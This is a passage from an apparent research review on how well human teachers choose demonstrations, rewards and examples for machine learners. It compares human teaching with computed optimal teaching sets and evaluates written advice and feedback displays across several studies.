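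Inefficient paths also call for a different kind of learner than efficient ones. Suppose a teacher in the two-road example starts where the detour is 11 times as long as the dark road, and takes the detour anyway to stress that dark ground is bad. A human observer would probably understand. A learner that assumes every choice is efficient would conclude that the cost ratio is at least 11 and rule out the true value of 10. The remaining volume would be 4.5 percent, less than the 5.6 percent left by the best honest demonstration, so the misleading demonstration would score better by that measure. If the teacher also walked in a circle on the way, no set of positive costs would fit the path, and the volume would fall to zero.

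Researchers therefore cannot score freely shaped demonstrations by remaining volume alone. They would need a learner that tolerates inefficient paths, such as the observer in Ho and colleagues' model, and a score based on the probability this learner assigns to the true reward or on how well it then acts on a new grid. They would also need to limit path length or penalise each step, because otherwise a teacher could keep adding evidence by looping. A program could then search the permitted paths for the one with the highest score.

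The coloured grid would suit such a test. With eight equally likely rewards, a perfect demonstration conveys three bits of information. Researchers could measure the average demonstration in the Do group, the average in the Show group and the best permitted path in bits.

Nobody appears to have directly compared people's demonstrations with an algorithmically optimal teaching set. Ho and colleagues came closest when they trained the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on people's paths and on the model's two highest-ranked paths, then compared the errors. But those two paths are the most informative for an observer that considers only eight rewards, so they are not necessarily the best for an algorithm that searches a continuous range of weights. Milli and Dragan compared real teachers with teachers simulated from the model, and found differences that a mixture of showing and doing only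 partly explains. Their simulated teachers are not optimal either, because they choose informative moves with some randomness. Ho and colleagues have released their data and code, so researchers could score the existing demonstrations against an optimal set without recruiting new participants.

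## How the shortfall depends on the learner being taught

Cakmak and Lopes scored every teacher against a single kind of learner, so their results can't show whether people teach badly in general or only teach that kind of learner badly. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to settling this, though it used rewards and punishments instead of demonstrations. Participants trained simulated dogs that differed only in how they learned, and the researchers compared the results with a computed optimum.

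### Six kinds of dog and one optimum

The dog is on a path of four tiles with a door, its home, at the right end. The teacher succeeds once the dog plans to walk right from every tile. The dog starts on the tile beside the door and learns about a tile only by moving off it, so the teacher has to coax it to the far end and then teach it to walk right on the way back.

The dogs are Q-learners. A Q-learner stores a value for each move from each tile and normally makes the move with the higher value. After a move, it replaces the stored value with

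(1 − α) × old value + α × (feedback + γ × value of the best move from the next tile).

The step size α sets the weight of new feedback relative to old, and γ is the discount factor, so a dog with γ = 0 ignores everything after the present move. Four of the six kinds of dog had α = 0.9 and differed in γ. The other two had γ = 0. One kept a running total of all feedback for each move, and the other kept a running average.

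Chuang and colleagues prove that the best possible teacher trains all these learners equally fast. The dog's plan depends only on which move has the higher value at each tile. A teacher who knows the update rule and can give feedback of any size can raise or lower the latest move's value past that of the alternative, so every training sequence for one dog has a matching sequence for another. A neural network they trained to find the best strategy needed 11 steps on average.

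The analysis covered 749 of the 791 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each trained three dogs of one kind. After each move, the person set a slider between −1 and 1. Training ended in failure if the dog hadn't learned after 40 steps.

All participants could see the dog's stored values and its current plan. For about half of them, the display also changed as they moved the slider, so they could preview the feedback's effect.

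| Kind of dog | Dogs trained, with preview | Dogs trained, no preview | Steps when successful, with preview | Steps when successful, no preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 51% | 47% | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% | 21.3 | 22.5 |
| γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% | 22.0 | 25.2 |
| Running total | 30% | 33% | 20.6 | 24.3 |
| Running average | 27% | 26% | 21.8 | 21.2 |
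| Optimal teacher, any dog | 100% | 100% | 11 | 11 |

Even with the easiest dogs, people failed about half the time and took roughly twice as many steps as the optimal teacher. Their feedback was far from random, though. When Chuang and colleagues shuffled each person's feedback for each move and gave it to 1,000 simulated dogs per person, none learned the plan.

### Why the short-sighted dogs were easier

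People did best with dogs that ignore the future and react strongly to the latest feedback. Chuang and colleagues call the dog with γ = 0 the "favorite student" and suggest that people expect learners to be predictable and easy to steer from one moment to the next. People did almost as well with the γ = 0.1 dog, a difference well within the margin of error.

Suppose a teacher gives the maximum reward of 1 for each move left, away from home. After three moves the dog is at the far end, and moving left has a value of 0.9 on each of the three tiles it moved from. The dog then steps right and again earns the full reward. On that tile it still prefers left, so it turns back, and the teacher gives the maximum punishment.

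- If γ is 0, the value of turning left falls from 0.9 to −0.81, and the dog now plans to go right.
- If γ is 0.9, the dog also takes account of the reward it expects after turning back. The value of turning left falls only to 0.51, so the dog will do it again.
- If the dog keeps a total or an average, the reward and the punishment cancel out. Left and right are level, and the dog picks one at random.

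An expert teacher avoids the problem by using very small rewards on the way out. With rewards of 0.01, a single full punishment is enough to turn even the dog with γ = 0.9 around. This dog can therefore still be trained within the slider's limits, but large early rewards make training harder. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people trained learners on a small grid and accidentally created loops that gave the learner more reward than finishing the task.

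The same calculation may explain why the preview helped so little. It made no reliable difference to the success rate, although successful teachers finished about two steps sooner on average. The preview showed the effect of a punishment given now, but the problem came from a reward given several steps earlier. It also added little information, because both groups could already see the learner's values and plans. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test whether seeing a learner's internal state helps.

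This also makes people's results weaker evidence of what they believe about the learner. Chuang and colleagues reason that if a perfect teacher would find all the dogs equally easy to teach, people must do better with the dogs that match their assumptions. But the proof that the dogs are equally easy covers only a teacher who plans perfectly and can give feedback of any size. Anyone who plans one step at a time would find the short-sighted dog easier, whatever they believed about it.

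The size of the shortfall also depends on which dogs Chuang and colleagues counted. They discarded 203 of the 2,247 dogs that learned in fewer than 11 steps, which they attributed to luck or a misunderstanding of the task. For example, a person who punishes every move can train a dog in four steps if it happens to walk left each time. But 11 steps is only the optimal teacher's average, which includes the runs where it trained a dog faster.

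The widths of the confidence intervals imply that each group lost roughly 10 to 23 dogs. Restoring them would raise the highest success rate from 51 to about 56 percent and the lowest from 22 to about 29 percent. The average number of steps in successful training would fall from about 22 to between 18 and 20. People would still fall well short of the optimum, and the short-sighted dogs would still be the easiest to teach.

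### Learners that expect a helpful teacher

Researchers can build a learner that learns more from each demonstration, instead of choosing one that people find easy to teach. Brown and Niekum did this with a version of Bayesian IRL that searches for rewards under which the teacher's demonstrations are both optimal and informative.

1. Compute the optimal policy for that reward.
2. Use SCOT, their method for computing teaching sets, to find demonstrations that would teach the reward, and keep as many as the teacher gave.
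3. Compare how closely the teacher's set and the computed set each pin down the policy.
4. Multiply the candidate's usual probability by exp(−λ × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two.

The number λ expresses confidence that the teacher is choosing well, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary Bayesian IRL.

In one example, an agent moves left or right along a row of orange, white and black states. A teacher who liked black best would have demonstrated walking the entire row. Because the teacher shows something else, the learner favours rewards that make orange and black equally good and both better than white. Ordinary Bayesian IRL, by contrast, gives the same likelihood to every reward consistent with the demonstration.

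Brown and Niekum also tested the learner on sorting balls into four bins, with 50 randomly drawn sets of preferences. It learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. However, SCOT supplied all the demonstrations, so the learner's assumption about its teacher was guaranteed to be true.

A human teacher can break that assumption. Suppose a map has two roads, as in the earlier examples, the true cost ratio is 10, and there are start squares for every whole-number value of *r*, the length of the detour relative to the dark road. A person picks *r* = 5 and takes the detour. An ordinary learner correctly infers that the ratio is at least 5. A learner certain that its teacher picks the best single demonstration infers that the ratio is between 5 and 6, because a teacher with a ratio of 10 would have started at *r* = 9. At *r* = 6, this learner would take the dark road, which has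 a total cost two-thirds higher than the detour's.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues' learner in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* also assumes a helpful teacher, and they did test it with people. At each step the teacher picks one example from a small batch, and the learner updates its estimate of the reward weights in the usual way. The learner then makes a second adjustment that, in effect, lets it learn from the examples the teacher passed over. This adjustment is proportional to the difference between the update from the chosen example and a weighted average of the updates from the whole batch.

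Twenty university students taught this learner and an ordinary one on five five-by-five maps, in random order. Squares were good, bad or neutral. At each step, the program drew arrows on ten randomly chosen squares to show the right direction from each, and the student picked the one they thought most helpful. Students could see the learner's current estimate of every square and the moves it would make.

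Yuan and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, the difference between the learned and correct policies, and the reward the learner then collected. The teacher-aware learner did better on all three (p < 0.01 in paired tests).

The second adjustment doesn't seem to have helped simply by making the learner change more with each example. When a program picked arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner had no advantage and its results varied much more. Human teachers' choices therefore contained useful information. Both learners might still have gained more from a better teacher, since the teacher-aware learner did worse with people than with a program that picked the best example at each step. Because that program chose examples one at a time, they aren't an optimal teaching set.

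The design also made the teacher's job easier by offering ten arrows to choose from. A teacher could still pick a poor one but couldn't overlook a situation, whereas in the navigation tasks people had to find the break-even state themselves.

Simulations show the possible gain more clearly. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), which had no human participants, artificial teachers chose demonstrations to signal their goal, and artificial learners took this into account. With 100 demonstrations per goal, this pair scored 0.62 on a combined measure of recognising and reaching goals, compared with 0.15 for a teacher and learner that did neither.

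### Reading too much into ordinary behaviour

The random-teacher control is an example of a danger that Milli and Dragan analyse in detail. A robot that assumes its teacher is demonstrating the task can draw conclusions from meaningless behaviour. In their example, a robot that expects ordinary behaviour sees a person walk on the pavement once and gives a two-thirds chance that the grass is forbidden, while a robot that expects teaching becomes certain of it, even if the person was just going somewhere. If the person later walks on the grass, the first robot can correct its estimate, but under the second robot's assumption the two walks together are inconsistent both with the grass being forbidden and with it being allowed.

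Milli and Dragan call a person literal if they just do the task and pedagogic if they choose moves to teach. A literal robot assumes people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes they are pedagogic. If the person and the robot share a payoff, the four pairings have a fixed ranking.

- A pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person, so a literal robot in its place does no better.
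- A pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.
- A literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so a pedagogic robot in its place does no better.

Together, these steps show that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. Mistaking a teacher for someone just doing the task is therefore never worse than the opposite mistake, though the proof doesn't show how much the two differ.

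The literal and pedagogic robots both received the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' experiment with safe and dangerous colours, and were scored on how often they picked the right reward from eight candidates. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic robot with the people who were teaching. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers that followed the model exactly.

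Real teachers evidently depart from the model. Milli and Dragan tested whether this is because some people behave literally even when asked to teach. When they simulated a group with the mix of behaviour they had estimated from the data, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to about 90 percent and the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so most of the discrepancy must come from other ways in which people differ from the model.

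Next they gave the pedagogic robot a better model of people, a mixture of teaching and doing that predicted the demonstrations far more accurately. Its guesses about people's goals didn't improve. They argue that a model can predict behaviour better but infer goals from it less well. In their small example, people have goal A or goal B and can give demonstration *x*, *y* or *z*. In nine recorded cases, goal A led to *x* twice and *y* once, and goal B led to *y* twice and *z* four times.

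| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often goal B leads to *y* | 1/3 (as recorded) | 2/3 |
| Chance of goal B after seeing *y* | 1/2 | 2/3 (as recorded) |
| Probability of the recorded behaviour | 4 times as high | |
| Probability given to the true goals | 1/8 | 4/27 |

Model 1 predicts better and Model 2 infers better. (The paper prints 8/81 in place of 4/27, which would reverse the result.) Model 2 infers better only because both models treat the goals as equally common, when goal B accounts for six of the nine cases. With the correct frequencies, Model 1 does better at both. The example therefore doesn't explain the colour experiment well, because people there presumably demonstrated all eight possible rewards equally often.

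### A learner that works out how it is being taught

A robot doesn't have to assume in advance whether a person is trying to show it what they want. Ho and colleagues point out that an observer could infer this and the person's goal at the same time. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea on human data in *How to talk so AI will learn*, but with language instead of demonstrations.

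Ninety-nine people used 2,772 messages to advise imaginary tourists on which mushrooms to pick. Each message either told the tourist to pick a certain mushroom or described how good a feature was, such as the colour green. Some tourists would visit only the patch the adviser could see, while others would go on to one or three unknown patches. Nearly everyone used both kinds of message, favouring instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting more.

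Sumers and colleagues compared several simulated listeners by the average reward each would earn in future patches. A literal listener, which took messages at face value, earned 0.79. Other listeners inferred which rewards would have made the message worth sending. That inference depends on how far ahead the adviser was thinking. Two listeners that made a fixed assumption about this earned 0.83 and 0.91. A listener that inferred it from the message earned 0.94, slightly more than one that knew the tourist's true itinerary (0.93), because advisers didn't follow the theory exactly.

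The result only partly answers Milli and Dragan's objection. Even the listeners with a fixed and often wrong assumption beat the literal one, the opposite of what happened with the colour demonstrations. This is probably because a message is always meant for somebody, so Sumers and colleagues' listeners had to work out how far ahead the adviser was thinking but never whether the adviser was communicating. Someone walking across a grid may not be trying to communicate. The researchers also tuned one of the listeners' settings on the same messages they used for the comparison, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

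### Changing the learner or changing the teacher

For demonstrations, Milli and Dragan's ordering gives a reason to work on the teacher first. A more helpful teacher can't lower the shared payoff if the learner stays literal, whereas making the learner read intent into people's behaviour can't raise it if they stay literal. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier to teach, and think simpler ones may be better.

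A cleverer learner can't recover information that the teacher never supplied. It can learn from the reason for a choice only if the teacher would have chosen differently for a different target. That was true of the arrows in Yuan and colleagues' study, but it is much less true of the common mistakes in the navigation tasks. Someone who always picks the longest path, or always starts close to the goal, will often pick the same square whatever the reward weights are. In those cases, the learner gains nothing from asking why they picked it. In Task 2, the average demonstration was nearly ten bits short of the optimum.

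The dog with γ = 0 was a simple learner and the easiest to train, but it needs separate feedback about every tile because it can't carry the value of reaching home back along the path. That is little work with four tiles, but on a grid of 81 squares the teacher would have to give a lesson for every square where the dog's first guess was wrong. Dallas and colleagues describe a related trade-off in robots that combine several ways of learning. People understand what the robot is learning better when the stages are visible than when they are hidden, but they often have to do more, such as labelling data or answering queries.

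Helping the teacher can improve teaching without any change to the learner. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it combinations of tokens, a task closer to teaching a concept than a series of actions. Participants wrote down what they meant to teach, and a language model matched their words to the concepts the robot could learn. For example, someone who meant to show three different shapes might have included two circles, so the robot learned only about the colours. Feedback that compared the intended lesson with what the robot had learned led to better teaching than feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback.

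What people learn this way may not carry over to another learner. Generous rewards work with a dog that ignores the future, because one punishment cancels their effect, but the same rewards make the dog with γ = 0.9 turn back towards the far end of the path. People who have practised on one kind of dog would need to know when they are teaching the other.

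## Written advice on choosing demonstrations

Half of Cakmak and Lopes's 80 participants read a short paragraph on choosing demonstrations before they taught a navigation task. Of those 40 people, 17 gave an optimal set, compared with 5 of the 40 who relied on their own judgement. The advised group also left less volume on average, but its average was still well above the optimum in every task.

### Turning an algorithm into instructions

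Cakmak and Thomaz distinguish two kinds of teaching guidance. Algorithmic guidance gives the teacher the steps of an algorithm that provably finds an optimal teaching set. Heuristic guidance describes what good examples have in common and leaves the teacher to find them.

The greedy search that computes teaching sets for IRL requires calculations that nobody can do in their head, so human teachers can't use it as guidance. Researchers can instead look at the examples that a search picks and describe the pattern as a rule. Cakmak and Thomaz take one such rule from MacGregor, who in 1988 studied the best order for showing examples to a classifier. MacGregor first ranked examples by how much each would improve the learner's model. This ranking put examples that resembled both categories ahead of typical ones, so MacGregor proposed a simpler rule that ranks examples by their distance from the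 boundary between the categories.

Cakmak and Lopes used the same approach for navigation. They ran their program on the four tasks and wrote down what the chosen start squares had in common. They advised teachers that the most informative paths show the robot every type of terrain and which path to take when several are viable. They added that a path is more informative if the alternatives starting nearby are also good, and less informative if they are obviously bad. Everyone in the advised group read the same advice, whichever task they were teaching.

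On the two-road map, where a dark square costs ten times as much as a light one, a start with *r* = 5 fails this test because the dark road costs twice as much as the detour. At *r* = 9 the dark road costs only a ninth more, so the advice leads to the right start, but only if the teacher compares costs. Someone who compares lengths would start at *r* = 1, where the two roads are equally long, and would leave half of the candidates still possible. The advice also leaves out that a trade-off may need one demonstration from each side of the break-even state, as Tasks 3 and 4 do.

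### Advised teachers in the navigation tasks

| Task | Optimal teachers without and with advice (of 10) | Mean volume without advice | Mean volume with advice | Volume of the optimal set | Shortfall removed, by volume | Shortfall removed, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 17% | 12% |
| 2 | 0 and 4 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 | 44% | 9% |
| 3 | 2 and 6 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 62% | 39% |
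| 4 | 0 and 3 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 | 41% | 18% |

The last two columns show the same improvement on different scales. In Task 2, the advice lowered the mean volume from 0.54 to 0.30, which is 44 percent of the distance to the optimum. Bits count halvings, so the same drop is less than one bit, while the optimum is almost ten bits away.

Neither figure describes a typical teacher in Task 2. Four of the ten advised teachers gave the optimal demonstration, so the other six must have left about 0.50 on average, hardly better than the 0.54 of people without advice. The reported standard deviation implies that those six differed little, so even the three of them who started in the bottom left corner and went through the junction can't have done much better by volume than the rest.

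Converting the group means into bits hides this. If each teacher's volume is converted before averaging, the advice removes about 41 percent of the shortfall in Task 2, 55 percent in Task 3 and 34 percent in Task 4, assuming that the non-optimal teachers within a group all left the same volume. These shares are much closer to those on the volume scale, because most of the improvement came from the extra people who found an optimal set.

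The figures for Task 1 are inconsistent. If four of ten teachers left 0.16 and the mean was 0.31, the standard deviation must be at least 0.13, but the paper reports 0.04. The four may have left more than 0.16, perhaps because the program drew one of several equally short paths from the right square and some paths convey less than others. In any case, the advice made little difference in Task 1.

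The paper's text and table also disagree about which improvements are statistically significant. According to the text, only the effect in Task 3 is significant, and Tasks 2 and 4 show positive trends. In the table, p is below 0.05 for Task 2 but is 0.07 for Task 3, 0.06 for Task 4 and 0.69 for Task 1. The printed means and standard deviations agree with the table, so Tasks 2 and 3 are probably swapped in the text. With ten people per group, the difference between 0.05 and 0.07 matters little. The counts are stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as 5 against 17 less than one time in 100. The gain is clearest in the tasks with uneven trade-offs, where 7 of 20 advised teachers and none of the 20 unadvised teachers found the optimal set.

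One detail of the procedure favours the advised group. According to Cakmak's thesis, the experimenters deleted the data of advised participants who said they had not understood the instructions, and replaced them. The thesis does not say how many were replaced. A later experiment with written instructions kept such people, and about 11 percent of participants reported trouble understanding. At that rate, Cakmak and Lopes would have replaced about five people. Even if all five had taught badly, the advised group's rate would still be 38 percent (17 of 45), three times the rate without advice.

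### Step-by-step instructions in classification

For some classification problems, researchers know an optimal teaching algorithm that people can follow. Cakmak and Thomaz chose conjunctions, categories defined by a list of feature values that must all be present. In one of their tasks, people taught a program to recognise an angry cartoon face. Each face had 16 features with two possible values each, and it was angry if the outer ends of the brows were raised and the mouth turned down, whatever the other 14 features were. The instructions were roughly as follows.

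1. Show an angry face.
2. Change every feature that doesn't matter and show the result, which is also an angry face.
3. Change one feature that matters and show the result as a face that is not angry. Then change it back and do the same with the next feature that matters.

After step 1, any subset of the face's 16 feature values might define the category, which leaves 65,536 possibilities. Step 2 reduces these to four, and the two faces in step 3 identify the right one, so four examples are enough. Many teachers who received no guidance changed one feature at a time, which Cakmak and Thomaz think would suit a human pupil. This method needs 14 faces to rule out what step 2 rules out with one.

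An early version of these instructions had mixed results in Cakmak and Thomaz's *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010). Twenty people first taught a simulated robot, without guidance, to recognise a house made of two coloured shapes. They then taught it to recognise an ice cream. For this second task, ten received the instructions and the other ten were only asked to use as few examples and questions as possible.

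| | First category, no guidance | Second category, asked to be brief | Second category, given the steps | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers who identified the category exactly | 8 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | all |
| Average recognition score over the first five examples (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The robot learned much faster from the people who had the steps, but only one of them taught the category in the minimum of five examples. Seven of the ten handled the positive examples well. Their mistakes were mostly in the negative examples, where people changed the same feature again instead of moving on to the next. For instance, someone who has already shown a pink cone as "not an ice cream" teaches the robot nothing by showing a green one. People who were only asked to be brief tended to stop too early, which suggests that motivation alone does not produce better teaching.

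Cakmak and Thomaz then reworded the steps and tested them in the first of the four experiments in their 2014 paper. Half of the 160 people in the experiment received the steps. Participants taught one of four face categories, with 8 or 16 features.

| | No guidance | Step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the category exactly | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Used the fewest possible examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
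| Learner's accuracy after as many examples as the optimal sequence contains | 0.39 | 0.82 |

An optimal teacher would have reached an accuracy of 1 by then, so the steps removed about 70 percent of the shortfall. The learner in this experiment answered "Not sure" unless every remaining possibility gave the same answer, and "Not sure" counted as wrong. It therefore scored low without guidance because it was often undecided, not because it misjudged faces. People given the steps also took less time overall, partly because the others spent much of their time testing the robot.

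### Rules of thumb

Cakmak and Thomaz used heuristic guidance in their other three experiments. They advised people to make positive examples as different from one another as possible and to choose negative examples that are nearly positive. For the animal pictures and gestures, they also told people that borderline positive examples are useful.

| Experiment | What people taught | People with guidance | Of these, people who reported no problem with it |
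|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cartoon faces, with steps | 80 | 57 |
| 2 | Cartoon faces, with rules of thumb | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | Pictures of polar bears among other animals | 20 | 19 |
| 4 | The Greek letter alpha, drawn with a mouse | 20 | 17 |

Experiment 2 used the same 16-feature faces as Experiment 1, so its rules of thumb can be compared directly with the steps from the earlier experiment. People taught better with the rules than with no guidance, but worse than with the steps. When eight features mattered, people with the rules took slightly longer and asked the robot more questions than people with no guidance. They complained that they didn't know how many faces to show or when to stop. Cakmak and Thomaz did not assign people to the three conditions at random, because the groups with no guidance and with the steps came from Experiment 1.

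The learner in Experiment 3 gave each new picture the label of the most similar picture it had seen, judging similarity only by colour. Participants chose from 25 pictures of polar bears and 25 of other animals. Two well-chosen pictures would have been enough to sort all 50 correctly. After five examples, learners whose teachers had the rules were almost perfect, and more accurate than learners whose teachers did not (p = 0.046). By the end, both groups of teachers had trained nearly perfect learners, because with only 50 pictures a teacher can make up for poor choices by showing more pictures.

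In Experiment 4, people drew the examples themselves, which is closer to giving demonstrations. The test consisted of 700 drawings by a separate group of 20 people, who had each drawn seven Greek letters five times. People with the rules drew near misses, such as shapes that differed from an alpha in one important respect, and their learners became significantly more accurate in less time than the learners of people without the rules. According to Cakmak's thesis, both groups still did much worse than a greedy program, whose first two examples brought the error down to about 13 percent. The program had an advantage because it chose its examples from the test drawings.

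### Why advised teachers still fall short

Many of the failures with step-by-step guidance came from mistakes in carrying out the steps. Of the 80 people who received the steps in Experiment 1, 57 reported no problems but only 17 taught optimally. At least 40 people therefore departed from the optimal sequence without noticing, and at least 16 of them didn't single out the right category. All 14 people who said the steps were hard to follow had trouble with the negative examples. One found it "a little hard to remember which ones had I switched already".

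Longer sequences give teachers more chances to make such slips. A teacher who gets each example right 90 percent of the time will complete a sequence of four without a mistake 66 percent of the time, but a sequence of ten only 35 percent. Problems with more features were also harder, and teachers with the steps came closer to the optimum with 8 features than with 16. But the steps helped most in the longer sequences, because people without them did so badly there.

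Unnoticed mistakes can do further harm because, Cakmak suggests, people who believe they have followed the guidance trust the result and test the robot less. In the 2010 experiment, participants asked an average of 6.1 test questions with the steps and 9.1 without guidance. Teachers without guidance could use these tests to find and fill gaps.

Even very short instructions do not guarantee precision. In the threshold experiment in Cakmak's thesis, the guidance was to show the bird egg closest to being a snake egg, then the snake egg closest to being a bird egg. Five of the 20 people given this guidance chose exactly that pair, compared with two of 20 without it. The eggs were a series of 100 gradually changing shapes, so many people chose eggs near the boundary instead of right beside it. After two examples, the guided group's learners had only marginally lower error than the unguided group's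 (p = 0.058).

People who follow a rule of thumb use their own idea of similarity to decide what counts as a borderline example. Several participants in the polar bear experiment chose a picture of a panda, which is similar to a polar bear for a person but not for a learner that compares colours. The phrase "good options" in the navigation advice is also open to interpretation. A worked example could make such rules clearer. In *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (2016), Suh, Zhu and Amershi showed or explained optimal teaching sets to people, and this improved the training of two simple classifiers.

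Another remedy is to ask people only for the steps they do well. Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (2011), propose that teacher and learner share the choice of examples. In the version Cakmak tested, teachers gave the two positive examples and then pressed a button that let the robot ask about the rest. In theory, this works as well as optimal teaching, because after two good positive examples the robot's own questions are as informative as the optimal teacher's negative examples. The ten people who taught this way gave nearly the most informative examples possible, and did significantly better than people who had only the steps or only the button.

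### Tips for teaching a physical robot

Cakmak also tested advice for people who teach a robot by moving its arm. The humanoid robot Simon learned to pour from one cup into another and to close a box. Teachers recorded a series of poses, and the robot moved in a straight line from each to the next. Nobody can compute an optimal teaching set for such skills, so Cakmak based the tips on common mistakes and on her own methods as an expert. Six people watched a video with the tips, which were to vary the demonstrations, especially by rotating the target object, to stay close to the target, and to avoid collisions as the arm moved between poses. Six others taught without the tips. All had five minutes per skill.

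| | Without tips | With tips | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring: coverage of the possible situations | 64% | 84% | 94% |
| Pouring: successful tests | 13% | 53% | 80% |
| Closing the box: coverage of the possible situations | 64% | 79% | 88% |
| Closing the box: successful tests | 53% | 67% | 100% |

The tips removed about two-thirds of the shortfall in coverage for both skills. They removed 60 percent of the shortfall in success for pouring, but only 29 percent for closing the box. People with tips used about five target positions per skill, while people without them used about three. Two of the six people without tips never moved the target, although they had practised the command for doing so. Another person without tips believed that starting from several points would make the robot less accurate, a misconception the tips directly address.

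Following the tips took time, and people who had them gave 6.5 demonstrations per skill instead of eight or nine. Two of the tips can also conflict, since demonstrations that vary a lot tend to move away from the target. Five of the six people seemed to follow one of these tips and ignore the other. The sixth combined them, as the expert did, by varying the poses within a small sphere around the target and gradually enlarging the sphere. One person with tips matched the expert on both skills.

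The twelve people's results varied widely, and the group without tips came from an earlier experiment, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, as in the navigation tasks, advice helped on average but brought only some people to the level of an expert.

### New instructions for each learner

Cakmak and Thomaz accept that written advice has to be rewritten for every learner, but argue that it need not be rewritten for every task, because which examples are informative depends on the learner and the type of concept, not on the particular concept. Their instructions for an angry face and for a face like Humpty Dumpty differ only in the name of the category. Cakmak and Lopes also used the same advice for all four navigation tasks.

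The evidence supports this claim only in a narrow range of cases. The navigation tasks used two small maps and a learner with three features, and the same written advice tripled the number of optimal teachers in Task 3 but had almost no effect in Task 1. Some support also comes from teaching by reward, where Sun and colleagues found that guidance improved robot learning by 89 percent on the skill people had trained with and by 70 percent on skills that were new to them.

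The same advice can do harm with a different learner. A robot that copies actions would learn nothing from a single path about what to do on the rest of the map, however well the teacher chose the start. Khan and colleagues' model implies that advice to begin beside the boundary would also be bad for a learner that does not yet know which feature matters.

Heuristic guidance needs rewriting less often than steps written for one type of concept. Cakmak and Thomaz expect the rule about borderline examples to suit most learners that work by separating categories, but in their second experiment such a general rule was less effective than the specific steps.

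Another option is to explain how the learner works and let people draw their own conclusions. Cakmak and Thomaz discuss a 2012 study in which Kulesza and colleagues gave people 30 minutes of training on how a recommendation system worked. Over five days, these people adjusted the system to their preferences better than others did. Cakmak and Thomaz, whose own sessions lasted only 10 to 20 minutes in total, doubt such explanations would be efficient for the learners they used, because even an expert would find it hard to work out the best way to teach a learner from a description of it.

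## Training teachers with feedback and practice on robots

Teachers get written advice before the robot has learned anything, but they can also learn to teach by watching what the robot does with their demonstrations. Several research groups have built displays that make this easier. Some of these groups then removed the display to test whether people still taught better than before.

Most of this work uses robot arms that people steer by hand or with a joystick. Because researchers can rarely compute an optimal teaching set for a robot arm, some test how much of the task the robot can do after the lesson. Others use movements simple enough that they can calculate the best demonstrations.

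### Scoring a teacher without an optimal set

Sena and Howard score teachers by results. In the plant-tray task, they count how many of the 100 plants the robot can remove after the lesson, whether or not the teacher demonstrated those particular plants. They call this share teaching efficacy, and divide it by the number of demonstrations to get teaching efficiency. In terms of the sets they use to define teaching failures (*B* for the whole task, *D* for the demonstrations and *R* for what the robot can do),

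efficacy = |*R* ∩ *B*| / |*B*| and efficiency = efficacy / |*D*|,

where the vertical bars stand for the number of members of a set. Abilities outside the task don't count, so a robot that can also pick up plants beside the tray scores no better for it.

Efficiency is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how far a teacher is from the best possible lesson. A teacher can score 100 percent only if a single demonstration teaches the whole task, which may be impossible. The measure also favours people who stop early, because later demonstrations usually teach less than earlier ones. Suppose there are 100 plants, and a teacher's first four demonstrations enable the robot to pick 35, 25, 15 and 7 new ones. After two demonstrations the robot can pick 60 plants and the efficiency is 30 percent. After four it can pick 82, but the efficiency has fallen to 20.5 percent.

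Studies of training usually report a percentage gain, which depends heavily on how badly people taught at first. If a score rises from *a* to *b* and the best possible score is *c*, the gain is (*b* − *a*)/*a*, while the share of the possible improvement achieved is (*b* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*). On a 100-point scale, a rise from 2 to 4 is a 100 percent gain but only about 2 percent of the possible improvement, while a rise from 80 to 90 is a 12.5 percent gain but half of the possible improvement. When researchers measure error and the lowest possible error is zero, the percentage reduction equals the share of the possible improvement achieved.

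### A map of where the robot succeeds

In Sena and Howard's first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning taught a small robot arm to get through a flat, 20 by 30 centimetre maze with two obstacles. They held the tip of the arm and led it from a start zone to a goal. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in the start zone, so the teacher's main choice was where to begin each demonstration.

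The learner represents each demonstrated path relative to its start, the goal and the obstacles, and combines these representations to produce a path from a new start. It can't improve by practising, so its abilities depend entirely on the demonstrations. To measure efficacy, a program generated a path from each of 140 points in the start zone and counted the paths that reached the goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving the maze.

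Everyone taught the task three times. The first time, they had no feedback and gave as many demonstrations as they thought necessary. The second time, a screen showed all 140 paths after each demonstration, with successful ones in green and failed ones in red. The third time, they saw the same display and also followed rules. They could begin anywhere, but had to give further demonstrations within 4 centimetres of the first until green paths surrounded it, and then work outwards from the successful area towards the side with the most red.

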